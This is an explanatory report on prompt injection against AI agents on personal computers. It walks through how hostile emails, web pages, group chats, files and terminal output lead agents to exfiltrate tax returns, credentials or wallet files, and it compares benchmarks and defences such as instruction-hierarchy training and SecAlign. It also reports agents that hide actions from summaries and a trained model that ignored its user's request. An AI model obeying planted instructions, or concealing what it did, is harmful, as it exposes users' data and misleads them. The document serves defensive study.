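# Prompt injection defence for AI agents on personal computers: hand-written skills and model-side safeguards compared

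## What is prompt injection, and why does it matter more on a personal computer?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting it one fragment at a time. The attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, hoping the model will act on them. In the definition given in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the instructions aim at something the user did not ask for, which makes this an attack.

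The harm from prompt injection depends on what the software can do. A chatbot that follows instructions from a web page gives its user a bad answer. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions such as reading a file or running a command and seeing their results. If it follows instructions from a web page, it can send the user's files to a stranger. Developers defend their agents by training the model to ignore such instructions and by adding a second model that checks the first. Users can also write their own rules in text files that the agent reads. Experiments can measure how much these hand-written rules add to the developer's safeguards, and how much each defence reduces the agent's usefulness.

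### The agent loop

Three agents for personal computers come up often in this field. According to Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, OpenClaw is an assistant that runs on the user's own hardware, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and passes them to a language model with access to files, commands and a browser. Anthropic's Claude Code runs in the terminal (the window where one types commands) and does mainly programming work. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent, and its command-line version also runs on the user's machine.

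In each case the model is one component. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, assembles the text it reads and carries out its actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in Codex. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to carry out one action, such as running a command. After carrying out a tool call, the harness adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a reply with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

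Each new prompt in Codex contains the previous one word for word, plus the latest call and its result, so the prompt keeps growing. The limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens (fragments of text) that the model can handle at once. When the conversation gets too long, the harness replaces it with something shorter. This matters to anyone who writes safety rules because, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear when Claude Code summarises it. The company advises users to put lasting rules in a standing file.

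OpenClaw's documentation page *Context* describes a sample session in which the system prompt, the harness's opening block of text, is 38,412 characters long. Of these, 1,742 come from AGENTS.md, a file where the user can put standing instructions. The prompt also lists the names, descriptions and locations of twelve skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular kinds of task. The model opens the full text of a skill when it needs it. Past messages, command output, attachments and the contents of any file or page the agent has read all go into the same context window as the system prompt.

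### Why the model cannot simply tell instructions from data

In Codex, every item in the opening prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), and the harness labels tool output as such. The model therefore doesn't receive a web page in exactly the same form as a user's request. But these labels only influence what the model produces next. No mechanism inside the model prevents it from following text with a low-priority label as a command.

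Older software had a similar problem and solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a web form, for example in the name field, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. In 2022 the programmer Simon Willison hoped for a language model that would also take instructions and data as separate inputs, but in April 2023 he called that extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

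The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes much the same view. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that a language model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token, so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls the language model inherently confusable.

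A model with no hard boundary between instructions and data can't be guaranteed to ignore a planted instruction. It might obey one once in ten thousand attempts or every second time, and only testing can establish the rate.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, a user enters text meant to override the developer's instructions to the model. In indirect injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

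Riley Goodside published examples of the attack against OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2022, and the next day Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection". Preamble had already found the weakness, and its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's private report to May 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

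One of Goodside's examples is an early test of a hand-written defence. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text that contained a planted instruction, and GPT-3 followed the instruction. He then added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and that it must not listen to them. GPT-3 still followed the planted instruction. We can infer little about current models from one example on a 2022 model, but users of agents still write this kind of defence, a warning placed in the same prompt as the attack.

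Indirect prompt injection is the main worry on a personal computer because the person typing is normally the owner, who gains nothing by attacking their own assistant. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that search results, web pages, emails, documents and pasted logs can all carry hostile instructions, even when only the owner can message the agent.

### What an agent on a personal computer can reach

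Anthropic distinguishes a chat assistant, which returns text that the user must apply, from an agent, which reads files, runs commands and makes changes itself. Claude Code can read the files in the folder where the user starts it, and files elsewhere with permission. Its broadest access comes from the shell, the program that runs typed commands, because the agent can run any command the user could.

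The data OpenClaw can reach is more personal. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists what the assistant needs to work as designed, including browser history, cookies, passwords and the secret keys that programs use to log in to online services. Cookies keep a browser logged in, so whoever controls the browser often needs no password. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it has reason to describe the access at its widest, and a cautious user can grant less. But the sandbox that would confine OpenClaw's commands is off by default.

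Email exposes the agent to text from strangers and gives it a way to send information out. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described attacks on assistants that combine these abilities by reading mail, looking up personal data and sending messages in reply. Email also makes some damage permanent. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit, but these copies can't reverse actions on remote systems, such as forwarding a document.

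Prompt injection can also affect later sessions through the agent's memory. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files on the user's disk and loads the long-term file at the start of a session. Claude Code similarly loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own memory file, whichever limit comes first. If an injected instruction leads the agent to write a false note into such a file, the harness will load that note the next day as part of the agent's own records, even though the email or web page behind it is gone. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats this as a separate kind of attack called memory poisoning. Because the files are plain text, a user who suspects tampering can at least open and read them.

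David C suggests judging the stakes by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent has, then asking what the worst outcome would be. For a chatbot with no tools, the worst outcome is a misleading answer, but for an agent with a shell, a logged-in browser and a mailbox, it is close to having a stranger use the computer. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security company Ox Security makes the same point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*: "The agent already has the permissions it needs."

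### An inbox with one hostile email

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise this morning's mail.

1. The harness assembles the context: its own system prompt, the user's instruction file, the lists of tools and skills, and the request.
2. The model returns a tool call to read the inbox. The harness fetches twelve emails and adds their text to the context.
3. Eleven are ordinary. The twelfth, from an unknown sender, asks whoever handles the mail to forward last year's tax return to an outside address.
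4. The harness sends the enlarged context to the model. If all goes well, the model writes the summary and perhaps mentions the odd request. If not, it returns a tool call to open the tax return.
5. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the context and queries the model again. The next tool call sends the file.
6. The model writes the summary. It may leave out what it has just sent.

OpenAI describes a prompt injection email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that succeeded in 50% of test attempts against ChatGPT. The email posed as a follow-up on restructuring and told the recipient's assistant to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to an external site. The user's request in the test told ChatGPT to check every source that could supply information about a new-employee process, which made the hostile email look relevant, so the attack might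 have succeeded less often with a plainer request.

Malicious requests are hard to recognise because emails are full of legitimate ones. A colleague who writes "please send me the slides" is also asking for a file, and sending it would be right if the user had told the agent to deal with the mail and not just summarise it. The two cases differ in who is asking and what the user wanted, and the wording of the email may show neither.

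Four defences could stop the tax return from leaving, at different places in the loop.

The developer trains the model beforehand so that a request found in an email is less likely to lead to a tool call. This defence acts inside the model, as it produces its next output with the twelve emails in the context. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT, which typically try to extract private information from a conversation, fail because the trained model refuses.

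A defensive skill acts at that same moment, but it does so by adding instructions to the context on how to recognise and refuse injected ones. For example, it might tell the agent to treat an email as something to report on and never as a source of orders. This text has to be in the context before the agent acts on any instructions injected through the emails, but OpenClaw loads the body of a skill only when the model opens it. A rule in AGENTS.md is in the context from the start. In either case, the model processes both the rule and the attack, and its next output depends on both.

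A guard model is a separate model that classifies content or actions as safe or unsafe. It could inspect the emails before they enter the context, or inspect the tool call before the harness carries it out. Claude Code's auto mode takes the second approach, using a classifier to review most actions and block those it rates as risky. In the inbox case, the guard would need to detect that emailing a tax return to a stranger is not part of writing a summary. This is easier to detect from the action than from the email alone. OpenAI finds that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

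An enforced rule is code that applies to tool calls regardless of what the model decides. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documents a point just before each tool call where a plugin can inspect the action and block it. Later plugins cannot undo the block. A rule that allows mail only to addresses in the user's contacts would stop the agent from emailing the tax return to the attacker, even if the model had followed the hostile email completely. It would also block the user's first message to a new client.

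### Attack success rate and utility

Researchers score these defences with two fractions. The attack success rate, or ASR, is

> ASR = attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal ÷ all attacked runs

and utility is

> Utility = legitimate tasks that the agent completes ÷ all legitimate tasks that the user gives it

Suppose a tester runs the inbox task 200 times with the hostile email in place, and the agent sends out the tax return in 30 of those runs. The ASR is 15%. If the agent also writes a good summary in 190 of 200 runs on a clean inbox, its utility on that task is 95%.

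Neither ASR nor utility means much alone. An agent that refuses every request has a perfect ASR of 0%, but its utility is also 0%. Real defences fail in the same way, though less severely. For example, a tester who reports only the ASR would rate a rule telling the agent to stop whenever an email contains a request as a success, because it would bring the ASR close to zero, but the rule would also stop the agent when the colleague asks for the slides.

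The ASR also depends on what the tester counts as success. OpenClaw cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which the rate was 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so an attack that got the agent to send the tax return would not have counted if the agent mentioned it in its summary.

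Even a low success rate per attack can add up over many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeded would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. A model that resists one email will probably resist a copy of it, but an attacker who sees what failed can write a better one. OpenClaw cites published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences when attackers adapt, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the attackers tried.

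## How do injected instructions reach the agent through web pages, messages and files?

The hostile email in the inbox example used one of many possible channels. An attacker can plant an instruction anywhere they can write and the agent will later read, such as a website, a group chat or the name of a file in the downloads folder. In tests on the same agent, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on where the researchers planted the instruction.

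### Web pages and screens

Anyone who runs a website can put instructions on it, and visitors can add their own to someone else's site through comments or job adverts. The agent reads the page when a search finds it or when the user supplies the link. It may read more than a person would see, because a page's source can include HTML comments, metadata and text styled to be invisible. The server also sends headers, lines of technical information that arrive before the page.

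Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases, added pages from two other search services, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Many of the others were in parts that a browser does display, but styling hid them, for example by shrinking the text to almost nothing.

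The effect of such text depends partly on how the harness converts the page for the model. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models when the pages were given as plain text, but fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format kept the page's structure. That structure shows which lines came from a comment or a header, while plain text runs them together with the article. The injections were mostly crude, and many were only requests for random numbers or a story, so a carefully written one might succeed more often.

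Some agents operate a browser or desktop by looking at screenshots. A screenshot leaves out page comments and headers but captures everything on display, including adverts and chat notifications unrelated to the task. Anyone who can get text onto the screen can therefore reach the agent. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts screenshots among the carriers of injected instructions, although its experiments cover only agents that work through a terminal.

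### Email, group chats and documents

Anyone who knows the user's address can write to the inbox, any member of a group chat can post in it, and anyone with access to a shared folder can add a malicious document. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) compared these channels on one agent in *LivePI*. They installed OpenClaw on a rented virtual machine and gave it a live browser, a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, and real Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram accounts that the researchers controlled. Most earlier tests had used simulated mailboxes and websites. The researchers also filled a folder with an invented user's files so that there was something to steal.

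Each LivePI case combines a channel, a technique and a goal.

- The seven channels are the three chat apps, email, a document on the computer, a tutorial posted on the web, and a link to a code repository.
- The twelve techniques are ways of presenting the attacker's request, such as making it the last item of an ordinary checklist or inventing a trail of approvals for it.
- The five goals are to email out wallet files, switch off the firewall and automatic security updates, download and run a script, forward a summary of private mail, and transfer cryptocurrency.

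There are 420 possible combinations, but many aren't feasible, and LivePI contains 169. An attack counted as a success only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged the transcripts, and the researchers checked the machine for concrete effects such as sent mail or changed firewall settings. The results for five models from early 2026 were as follows.

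| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Repository link | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

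The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Group chats account for 15 of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures. Without them, its attack success rate would be about 2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's would still be about 23%. The bottom row therefore understates how much the models differ in handling planted text.

The group-chat result is due more to the harness than to the models. By default, the tested version of OpenClaw let any group member address the agent, and the harness added their messages to the context with the role "user", the same role it gives the owner's requests. Text from emails and web pages arrived as tool results, which marks it as outside material. The attacker therefore didn't need to disguise the request, and just mentioned the agent by name and stated what they wanted. This worked even from an account that the owner had never approved for private messages.

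Zhao and colleagues call the role labels one of the main causes. Training a model to give priority to its user wouldn't help much here, since the label marks the stranger as the user. OpenClaw separately restricts which tools non-owners can use, but those restrictions didn't stop the attacks in this deployment.

In the document test, the planted text was in a to-do list that the user asked the agent to complete in order. In the email test, the user asked it to check the five latest messages and reply. Zhao and colleagues identify two recurring failures. In tasks like these, the agent carries out a planted instruction because it is mixed in with the steps of legitimate work. The other failure is trusting unverified people in a shared chat.

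The to-do list test somewhat favours the attacker, because the user has told the agent to do whatever the list contains. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the tutorial test the user also asked the agent to follow the steps, and four of the five models never obeyed the planted one. The planted text came after the end of the tutorial, as a footnote, a tip or a comment, so it may have looked less like one of the steps. LivePI doesn't test this possibility separately. It also reports no repeated runs, so small differences between models are weak evidence.

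### Code repositories

Anyone can publish a code repository, and the agent reads one when the user asks it to install a package, fix a bug or set up a project. An attacker can plant instructions in a repository's documentation and code comments, just as on a web page. The repository may also contain skills or an AGENTS.md file.

Unlike the others, LivePI's repository attack works without the model obeying any planted text. The package looks like a set of programming tools, but part of its code runs as soon as the agent imports it. A rule that tells the agent to ignore instructions in outside content wouldn't stop this attack. The user would need a rule about inspecting code before running it, or about which packages the agent may install.

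The attack succeeded in all four cases against four of the models and in two of four against Claude Opus 4.6. These success rates are very uncertain because there were so few cases. At the usual 95% confidence level, four successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 40%. Zhao and colleagues treat the result as a warning about severity, not as an estimate of how often such attacks would work.

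### File names, archives and terminal output

An agent with a shell also takes in text that few people would think of as a message. Listing a folder puts the file names into the context, and unpacking an archive brings in whatever its creator packed. Whoever made the files controls their names and contents. Running a command adds everything it prints, which can include text from a remote server, a log or the author of a package.

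Nguyen and colleagues built INFUSE to test such channels during long jobs. Its 40 tasks include bug fixes, file organisation and software set-up, and each runs in a container, an isolated environment that stands in for a computer. The agent issues one shell command per turn and usually has at most 30 turns. The 56 attacks have goals ranging from stealing keys to installing a malicious package. The attacker's text goes into one or more of five places: a file name, a file's contents, a configuration file, terminal output or an archive.

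INFUSE separately records where the agent reads the text, using 12 categories it calls surfaces. Two cover ordinary files and their contents. The others are configuration files, repository information, file metadata, logs, error messages, terminal output, network traffic, files the agent generated, and the output from building and from running a container. Some of this text, such as an error message, appears only as the agent works.

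Across 19 models and 26,220 attacked runs without added defences, the mean attack success rate was 19.6% when judged by a language model. Automatic checks for concrete traces, such as a changed credential, gave a rate of 15.4%. The language model may have missed many successful attacks. In a sample that deliberately included disputed runs, it missed 24 of the 60 in which people saw the agent follow the injected instructions.

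Nguyen and colleagues report success rates by task, not by surface, so INFUSE doesn't establish which of the 12 surfaces is weakest. The mean ASR was 51.6% for technical writing, 49.9% for file organisation and 47.9% for setting up software dependencies, but only 4.6% for image processing. One task about security had a rate of 49.1%. In the five high-rate tasks that the researchers examined closely, the user's request told the agent to read certain material, and the agent explored its surroundings before acting. This fits the idea that agents are most exposed when their work consists of reading, but the researchers chose these tasks for their high rates and didn't compare them with low-rate tasks.

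One run shows how injected instructions in terminal output can do harm. The user asked GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to remove weak cryptography from a Python project. The output of the first command contained a fake audit notice saying that work could not continue until the cloud credentials were checked. The agent opened the credentials file, copied its contents into another file and then returned to removing the weak cryptography.

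As with the to-do list in LivePI, the agent treats the attacker's request as a step of the job. This can be hard for the user to notice because the agent may still finish the user's task. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as prerequisites and had an attack success rate of 26.3%, yet it completed the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

INFUSE's absolute rates may not apply to commercial harnesses. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack and reran them in Claude Code or Codex. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. Some of this drop is probably due to chance, because the rerun included only combinations that had worked the first time, but the harness appears to make a substantial difference.

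### Attacks that resemble ordinary work

According to OpenAI, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or information. Early attackers could add a direct order to a Wikipedia article, and AI models that read it would often comply. As models became less vulnerable to this, attackers began to give reasons and context for their instructions.

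The email that succeeded in half of OpenAI's tests, for example, might well fool a busy person. It refers to a meeting the previous Thursday and lists several tasks, two of which are ordinary office work, finishing some job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department. It claims that the assistant already has full authorisation and describes the outside site that is to receive the employee's details as a compliance system.

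OpenAI supports its claim with this email and its own experience, and gives no figures for how common such attacks are. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases that tell the model to drop its task, so their finding that 99% of the injections in their collection do this directly doesn't count against OpenAI's claim. Their method would have missed the restructuring email.

This limits what filters that look for suspicious strings can catch. Such a filter can catch a demand to ignore all earlier instructions, because few honest emails contain one, but the restructuring email can work without any such phrase. The facts that would expose it, such as whether Thursday's meeting took place and who owns the outside site, aren't in the text the filter examines. A list of forbidden phrases that a user writes into a skill has the same weakness, though the model can also use the rest of the context.

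OpenAI concludes that developers should assume some attacks will deceive the agent and should limit what a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's systems cap how much the worker can refund.

In OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs both a source and a sink. A source is a way to influence the agent, such as an email from a stranger. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to an outside address. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url aims to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and prompts the agent to find another way.

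### The defences in LivePI and INFUSE

Zhao and colleagues built a two-layer defence for OpenClaw. The first layer is a string filter that scans text before the model reads it, looking for six kinds of pattern, including orders to ignore earlier instructions and false claims of authority. The second layer inspects each tool call before the harness carries it out, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for the user's approval. The decision depends on the command, the files involved, the destination and whether the session has already accessed sensitive material. If several rules apply, the strictest one is used.

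The built-in rules didn't describe resources such as wallets and firewalls precisely enough, so the researchers added seven rules for the test. These covered wallet files, firewall settings, email, sensitive documents, credentials, sharing with outsiders and system configuration. With the defence running, the attack success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to 0%. In a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls. The defence held eight for approval and blocked one. These counts measure how often the defence interrupts the agent, but not utility, because the researchers don't report how many of the tasks the agent completed.

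Zhao and colleagues warn that the 0% is not evidence of general protection. They tailored the defence to LivePI, whose attack goals include transferring a little cryptocurrency and disabling a firewall, and tested it with only one model. An attack also counted as stopped if the defence asked the user for approval, which assumes that the user refuses. Because both layers ran together, the experiment can't show whether the string filter contributed anything.

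INFUSE tested written warnings on a subset of tasks and attacks where undefended agents did badly, with a mean attack success rate of 58.2%. Nguyen and colleagues put the user's task in brackets, told the agent to follow only the instructions inside them, and repeated a short reminder after every command's output. With these warnings, the mean attack success rate fell to 14.3%, compared with about 44% for each of two guard models.

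This is encouraging for people who write rules by hand, but a line in AGENTS.md is a weaker version of the same defence, because it appears at the start of the context and the harness doesn't repeat it after every tool call. The effect on utility varied widely, from a gain of 42 percentage points for one model to a loss of 17 for another. Some models ran on fewer tasks with the warnings than without a defence, so the averages aren't exactly comparable.

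Nguyen and colleagues also adapted two published systems of enforced rules to INFUSE's shell commands, and neither measurably reduced ASR. This need not contradict LivePI, because the two benchmarks count attacks differently. LivePI counts only attacks that achieve their goal, whereas INFUSE's judge treats an agent as compromised if it acts on the planted instruction, even when the attempt fails. An enforced rule could therefore block every harmful command and leave INFUSE's ASR unchanged.

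### Attacks seen in use

All the success rates above come from researchers who attacked agents they controlled. It was also outside researchers who reported the restructuring email to OpenAI. There is less evidence of what real attackers do, and most of it comes from the public web, which anyone can inspect.

Injection on web pages is rare as a share of the web, although Khodayari and colleagues describe it as widespread. In Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, they found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight in a million. These pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts. The true number must be higher, since the search covered only known phrases.

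Site operators placed 81% of these injections on their own pages. Comments and similar posts by visitors accounted for under 2%, and most of the rest came from material such as job postings on other people's platforms. Most injections also had purposes other than theft. In the full collection, about 4,000 tried to keep AI systems from using the site's content, 3,000 tried to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 promoted someone's reputation.

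Google found a similar pattern in April 2026 after searching the same archive for known phrases, classifying the matches with its Gemini model and having people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise the page, or attempts to promote a business or keep agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others told the agent to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to succeed, and it saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

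Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, and a study of this kind cannot cover private email. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of injections on live websites in the same week as Google.

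The 2026 evidence on injection through email and documents concerns tools for sale. In July, Tarre (2026) reported in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that the security company Proofpoint had seen criminals on closed forums develop, refine and advertise tools for indirect injection. Cybersecurity Dive gives the price as $150 a month and lists PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invites as the carriers. Calendar invites are convenient for attackers because a stranger can send one and an agent that manages the user's schedule will probably read it. Proofpoint, which sells email security, interprets the forum activity as a sign that criminals are preparing to attack AI assistants. An advert on such a forum doesn't show that the tool works or that a buyer has used it successfully.

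## How is a model trained to ignore injected instructions?

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the billions of numbers its output depends on. Developers first train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. To teach it to ignore injected instructions, they need examples with instructions in places the model shouldn't take orders from, and a way to score its responses. Much of the work goes into keeping the model from learning to refuse whenever something looks suspicious.

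### Ranking system, user and tool text

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the language models of its time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, even those from strangers. It proposes ranking the sources of text and training the model to defer to the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. The original ranking had three levels: the system message from the model's provider, the user's message and the results of tool calls. The training used artificial conflicts and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

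OpenAI has since added a level for developers who build applications on its models. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order as system, developer, user, tool, and define how it works. Start with all possible responses and keep only those that satisfy the system message. Then narrow the set level by level, but skip any level whose instructions would leave nothing. In symbols,

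> Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

where Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, and Bᵢ is the set still allowed after that level. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the user's request drops out.

Taken literally, this rule wouldn't stop the hostile email in the inbox example, because an agent can both summarise the mail and forward the tax return, so the two instructions don't conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes how the 2024 training dealt with this by treating requests for unrelated tasks as conflicts too. But the model then has to judge what is related, and attacks such as the restructuring email are written to make the attacker's request look like part of the job.

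Guo and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a blank slot for a low-ranking message. A second model without safety guardrails writes that message. It tests a draft on the model in training and revises it based on the result until its budget runs out. A short program then grades the responses to the final version. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder to resist because they have to work on a model that keeps improving.

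One group of tasks penalises needless refusal. It contains harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. When Guo and colleagues left this group out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety evaluations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Training on the full set of tasks raised the robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after it, when they made about 52 attempts per task. Training made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

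Grading in these tasks depends on the high-ranking instruction, so the model never has to work out whether an email in a long job is legitimate. Resistance to instructions in tool results mostly has to carry over from simpler conflicts. It did carry over to OpenAI's internal injection test, where the score rose from 44% to 100%, but the score on the public test CyberSecEval 2 rose only from 88% to 91%. The internal test's attacks were fixed in advance, so the perfect score doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts.

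Guo and colleagues also tested five additions outside the model, including written reminders of the hierarchy and checks by a second model. Some made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with little loss of capability. With the trained version, small gains in robustness came with larger losses in capability, and some additions made it less robust. A hand-written rule may therefore help a well-trained model less than a weak one.

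### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) approximates the two-input design that Willison had hoped for, with a front end that formats the input and a model fine-tuned to use that format.

The front end receives the instruction and the data separately, then joins them with separators made from reserved tokens. It also deletes any text in the data that imitates those separators, so an attacker who writes an email can't forge the separator that begins a genuine instruction.

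The training set starts with ordinary examples, each with an instruction, some data and a good answer. The researchers leave half of these unchanged to preserve the model's usefulness. In a quarter, they add an instruction from another example to the data. In the last quarter, they also add a fake answer before the extra instruction, so that the original task appears to be finished. The target answer always responds only to the original instruction.

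Chen and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with injected instructions to print a fixed word. Hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time before training and at most 2% afterwards. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed. However, attacks that another language model refined for each example still succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Attacks optimised using the target model's weights succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

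These attacks can work because StruQ separates the channels only in the front end, whereas a parameterised database query keeps them separate throughout. The model reads both channels as one sequence of tokens, and only its training makes it treat the part after the separator differently.

### One preference pair from the inbox

*StruQ* shows the model only the right answer during training. *SecAlign* (2024) also supplies a wrong answer and trains the model to prefer the right one. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) improved the method. The following training pair applies its recipe to the inbox example.

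- The input, x, is the user's instruction to summarise the morning's mail, followed in the data section by twelve emails, including the planted request for the tax return.
- The preferred response, y_w, is what the untrained model writes when it gets the same inbox without the planted request, in other words an ordinary summary.
- The rejected response, y_l, is what the untrained model does when it gets the planted request alone, as a genuine instruction. Here it would start by opening the tax return.

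The training examples are simple and contain no dangerous requests. In one, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the accompanying data contains the word "omelette" and a question about the origins of yoga. The model learns to ignore the question because it appears in the data, so it doesn't need to recognise harm.

For each pair, training minimises the direct preference optimisation loss:

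> L(θ) = −log σ(m), where m = β · log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

Here θ stands for the weights being trained. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives response y to input x, and π_ref(y | x) is the corresponding probability for a frozen copy of the model made before training. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly departures from the frozen copy affect the loss. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

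The gradient, written ∇, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way:

> −∇L = β · σ(−m) · [∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]

The first term in the brackets makes the summary more likely, and the second makes opening the tax return less likely. The factor σ(−m) scales both changes. At the start the two copies are identical, so m is 0 and the factor is ½. If training makes the summary ten times as likely as before and opening the tax return a hundred times less likely, m rises to about 0.69 and the factor falls to about ⅓. The factor keeps shrinking as the model learns to prefer the summary, but it never reaches zero.

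The loss rewards any change that widens the gap between the two responses relative to the frozen copy, whether or not the model widens it for the right reason.

### A model that ignored its user

SecAlign always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger open model, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent is often the user's request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, a model trained with injections only at the end returned an empty reply.

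Meta SecAlign fixes this by placing about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. It also uses the model's own responses as training answers. SecAlign used answers from an older model, so training also changed the style and quality of the model's responses. The results below come from AgentDojo, which simulates tool-based tasks such as banking and office work, and from WASP, which tests web browsing. The last row shows results for attacks optimised with access to the model's weights.

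| Llama-3.3-70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo utility | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
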